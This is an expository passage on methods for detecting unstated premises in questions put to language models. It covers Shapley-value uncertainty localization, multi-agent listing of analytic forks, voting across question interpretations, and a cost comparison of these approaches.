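A long list of possible premises is of little use unless the user can tell which ones affect the answer. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) automate this check in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*. One model marks the ambiguous phrases in a question, and another writes alternative premises for each phrase. A third answers the question under every combination of premises, and a fourth groups the answers by meaning. The question "How tall is the tallest building in the city?" has two ambiguous phrases, and two premises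 for each give four combinations.

The method measures how much a set of premises *C* affects the answer *Y* by

I(Y; C) = H(Y) − average H(Y | C).

Here H is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier. The first term is the entropy of the answers from all the versions pooled together, and the second is the average entropy within a version. In the hospital example, the two versions with a premise together produced 31 answers for A and 29 for B, an entropy of about 1 bit. The average within a version was 0.28 bits, so the premise accounts for roughly 0.7 bits.

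When several premises interact, their separate effects may not add up to the total. Lee and colleagues divide the total with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages each premise's contribution over every order in which the premises could be settled. Suppose that settling premise 1 alone removes 0.2 bits of entropy, settling premise 2 alone removes 0.4, and settling both removes 1. Premise 1 contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Premise 2 contributes 0.4 if it comes first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is 0.6. The shares add up to 1, and the user should clarify premise 2 first because its share is larger.

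This method detected ambiguous questions better than earlier methods on two standard datasets. Its limitation for finding hidden assumptions is that it looks for premises attached to a phrase. Nothing in "Is the train or the car cheaper?" refers to the number of travellers, so a model that marks ambiguous phrases could easily overlook it. The calculation also uses only the answers to the clarified versions, so it can show that a premise would change the answer, but not that the premise caused a particular split.

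### One model lists and another checks

Gao and Xiao moved from a panel to a list because most of the 150 agents in their trading data experiment had rediscovered the same few forks. In the new system, one agent reads a published study and its data and lists the choices the researchers could have made differently. A second agent then checks whether each option is defensible, before any results exist that might influence it. Other agents run the analyses and review the code.

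For ten published studies, the first agent proposed 1,857 options. The second rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The system then ran a selection of the defensible analyses to see which choices affected the conclusion. In one study, the published result held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. Running the analyses addresses the main problem with Scott Roberts's list of assumptions, which was that readers had to guess which ones mattered.

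Gao and Xiao also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a second company, repeat the whole process. The two models agreed on 221 of the 334 options that could be compared (66%). They agreed more often on statistical methods (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%). Choices about what to measure and in whom are closer to the premises a question leaves out. Six of the ten overall verdicts were the same. In one of the other four, GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed controlling for a trend that already differed between the groups, and the published result held in 46% of its analyses, compared with 10% of the first model's.

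In every case Gao and Xiao observed, omitting a fork made the published result look more robust than it did with the fork included. They therefore recommend combining the lists from several models. This is some of the best evidence that one model isn't enough, but it supports asking a panel to propose premises, which is different from asking it for answers and looking for a split.

Models can also leave the same item off their lists. All 150 agents in the trading experiment fitted a trend line by ordinary least squares. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams had. The instructions may have steered the agents towards a trend line. Even so, a user who combined all the agents' choices would not have learned of the other approach.

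### Accuracy is a different goal

*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) comes closest to comparing one model with several. GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of each yes/no question. The majority answer came from one model answering all three interpretations in one arrangement, and from three models answering the same interpretation in the other.

Voting across interpretations was more accurate than voting across models. With GPT models, voting across interpretations scored on average 1.4 percentage points below the best member of the group, while voting across models scored 3.7 points below. With Llama models, voting across interpretations scored 11.1 points above the best member, while voting across models scored 10.5 points below.

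The Llama result is hard to trust. On one dataset, Llama 2's answers to the three interpretations were right 9%, 7% and 8% of the time, but the vote was right 54% of the time. At most 24% of the questions had even one right answer among the three, so a simple vote could not have reached 54%. The separate answers and the vote were probably scored differently. The GPT result is more plausible but less impressive. On two of the three datasets, GPT-4 did better with the original question (80.4% and 74.9%) than with a vote across interpretations (77.9% and 69.7%).

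The experiment also rewards matching the one official answer to each question, rather than finding premises, although Rosales and Miret judged a third of the questions in a sample from one dataset to be ambiguous. A majority vote hides the minority answer, so someone looking for a hidden assumption should keep all three interpretations and their answers. The same model may be better at producing accurate votes but worse at producing readings that nobody had considered.

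### What each approach costs

The number of replies gives a rough comparison. Every row of the table except the first assumes that the user tests one premise in two versions.

| Approach | Replies needed | Replies for each further premise |
|---|---|---|
| One model lists the missing premises | 1 | 0 |
| One model lists them, then answers both versions | 3 | 2 |
| Three models, each asked once, with a control | 12 | 6 |
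| Six models, each asked five times, with a control | 120 | 60 |

For a short question, even 120 replies may cost little money, but someone has to compare them. The number of replies grows faster with Lee and colleagues' method, because it tries every combination of premises. Five ambiguous phrases with two premises each give 32 combinations, and five answers to each combination make 160 replies.

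Costs are much higher when each reply is a full data analysis. Gao and Xiao's new system cost between $28 and $96 per study, with a median of $56, while the experiment with 150 agents cost $1,558. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger experiment covered six questions and three rounds of work on a very large dataset. The new system saves money mainly by listing each fork once instead of paying many agents to rediscover it.

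These costs favour starting with one strong model and asking it for a list of premises. A small panel of models can then answer the original question separately. If their answers differ, the user tests the listed premises that could explain the difference, or looks for a new one if none could. If the answers agree, the user should still test any listed premise that would matter a great deal if wrong, such as the patient's assumed age in a question about a dose.

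No experiment described here tests whether the panel adds enough to justify the extra replies. A fair comparison would need to mix complete questions with questions from which researchers had removed a known premise. One group of users would see a single model's list of assumptions, another would see the separate answers of a panel, and a third would see lists from several models, with the same total number of replies in each case. The researchers would count how many missing premises each group found and how many irrelevant ones it added, and measure how long the search took.
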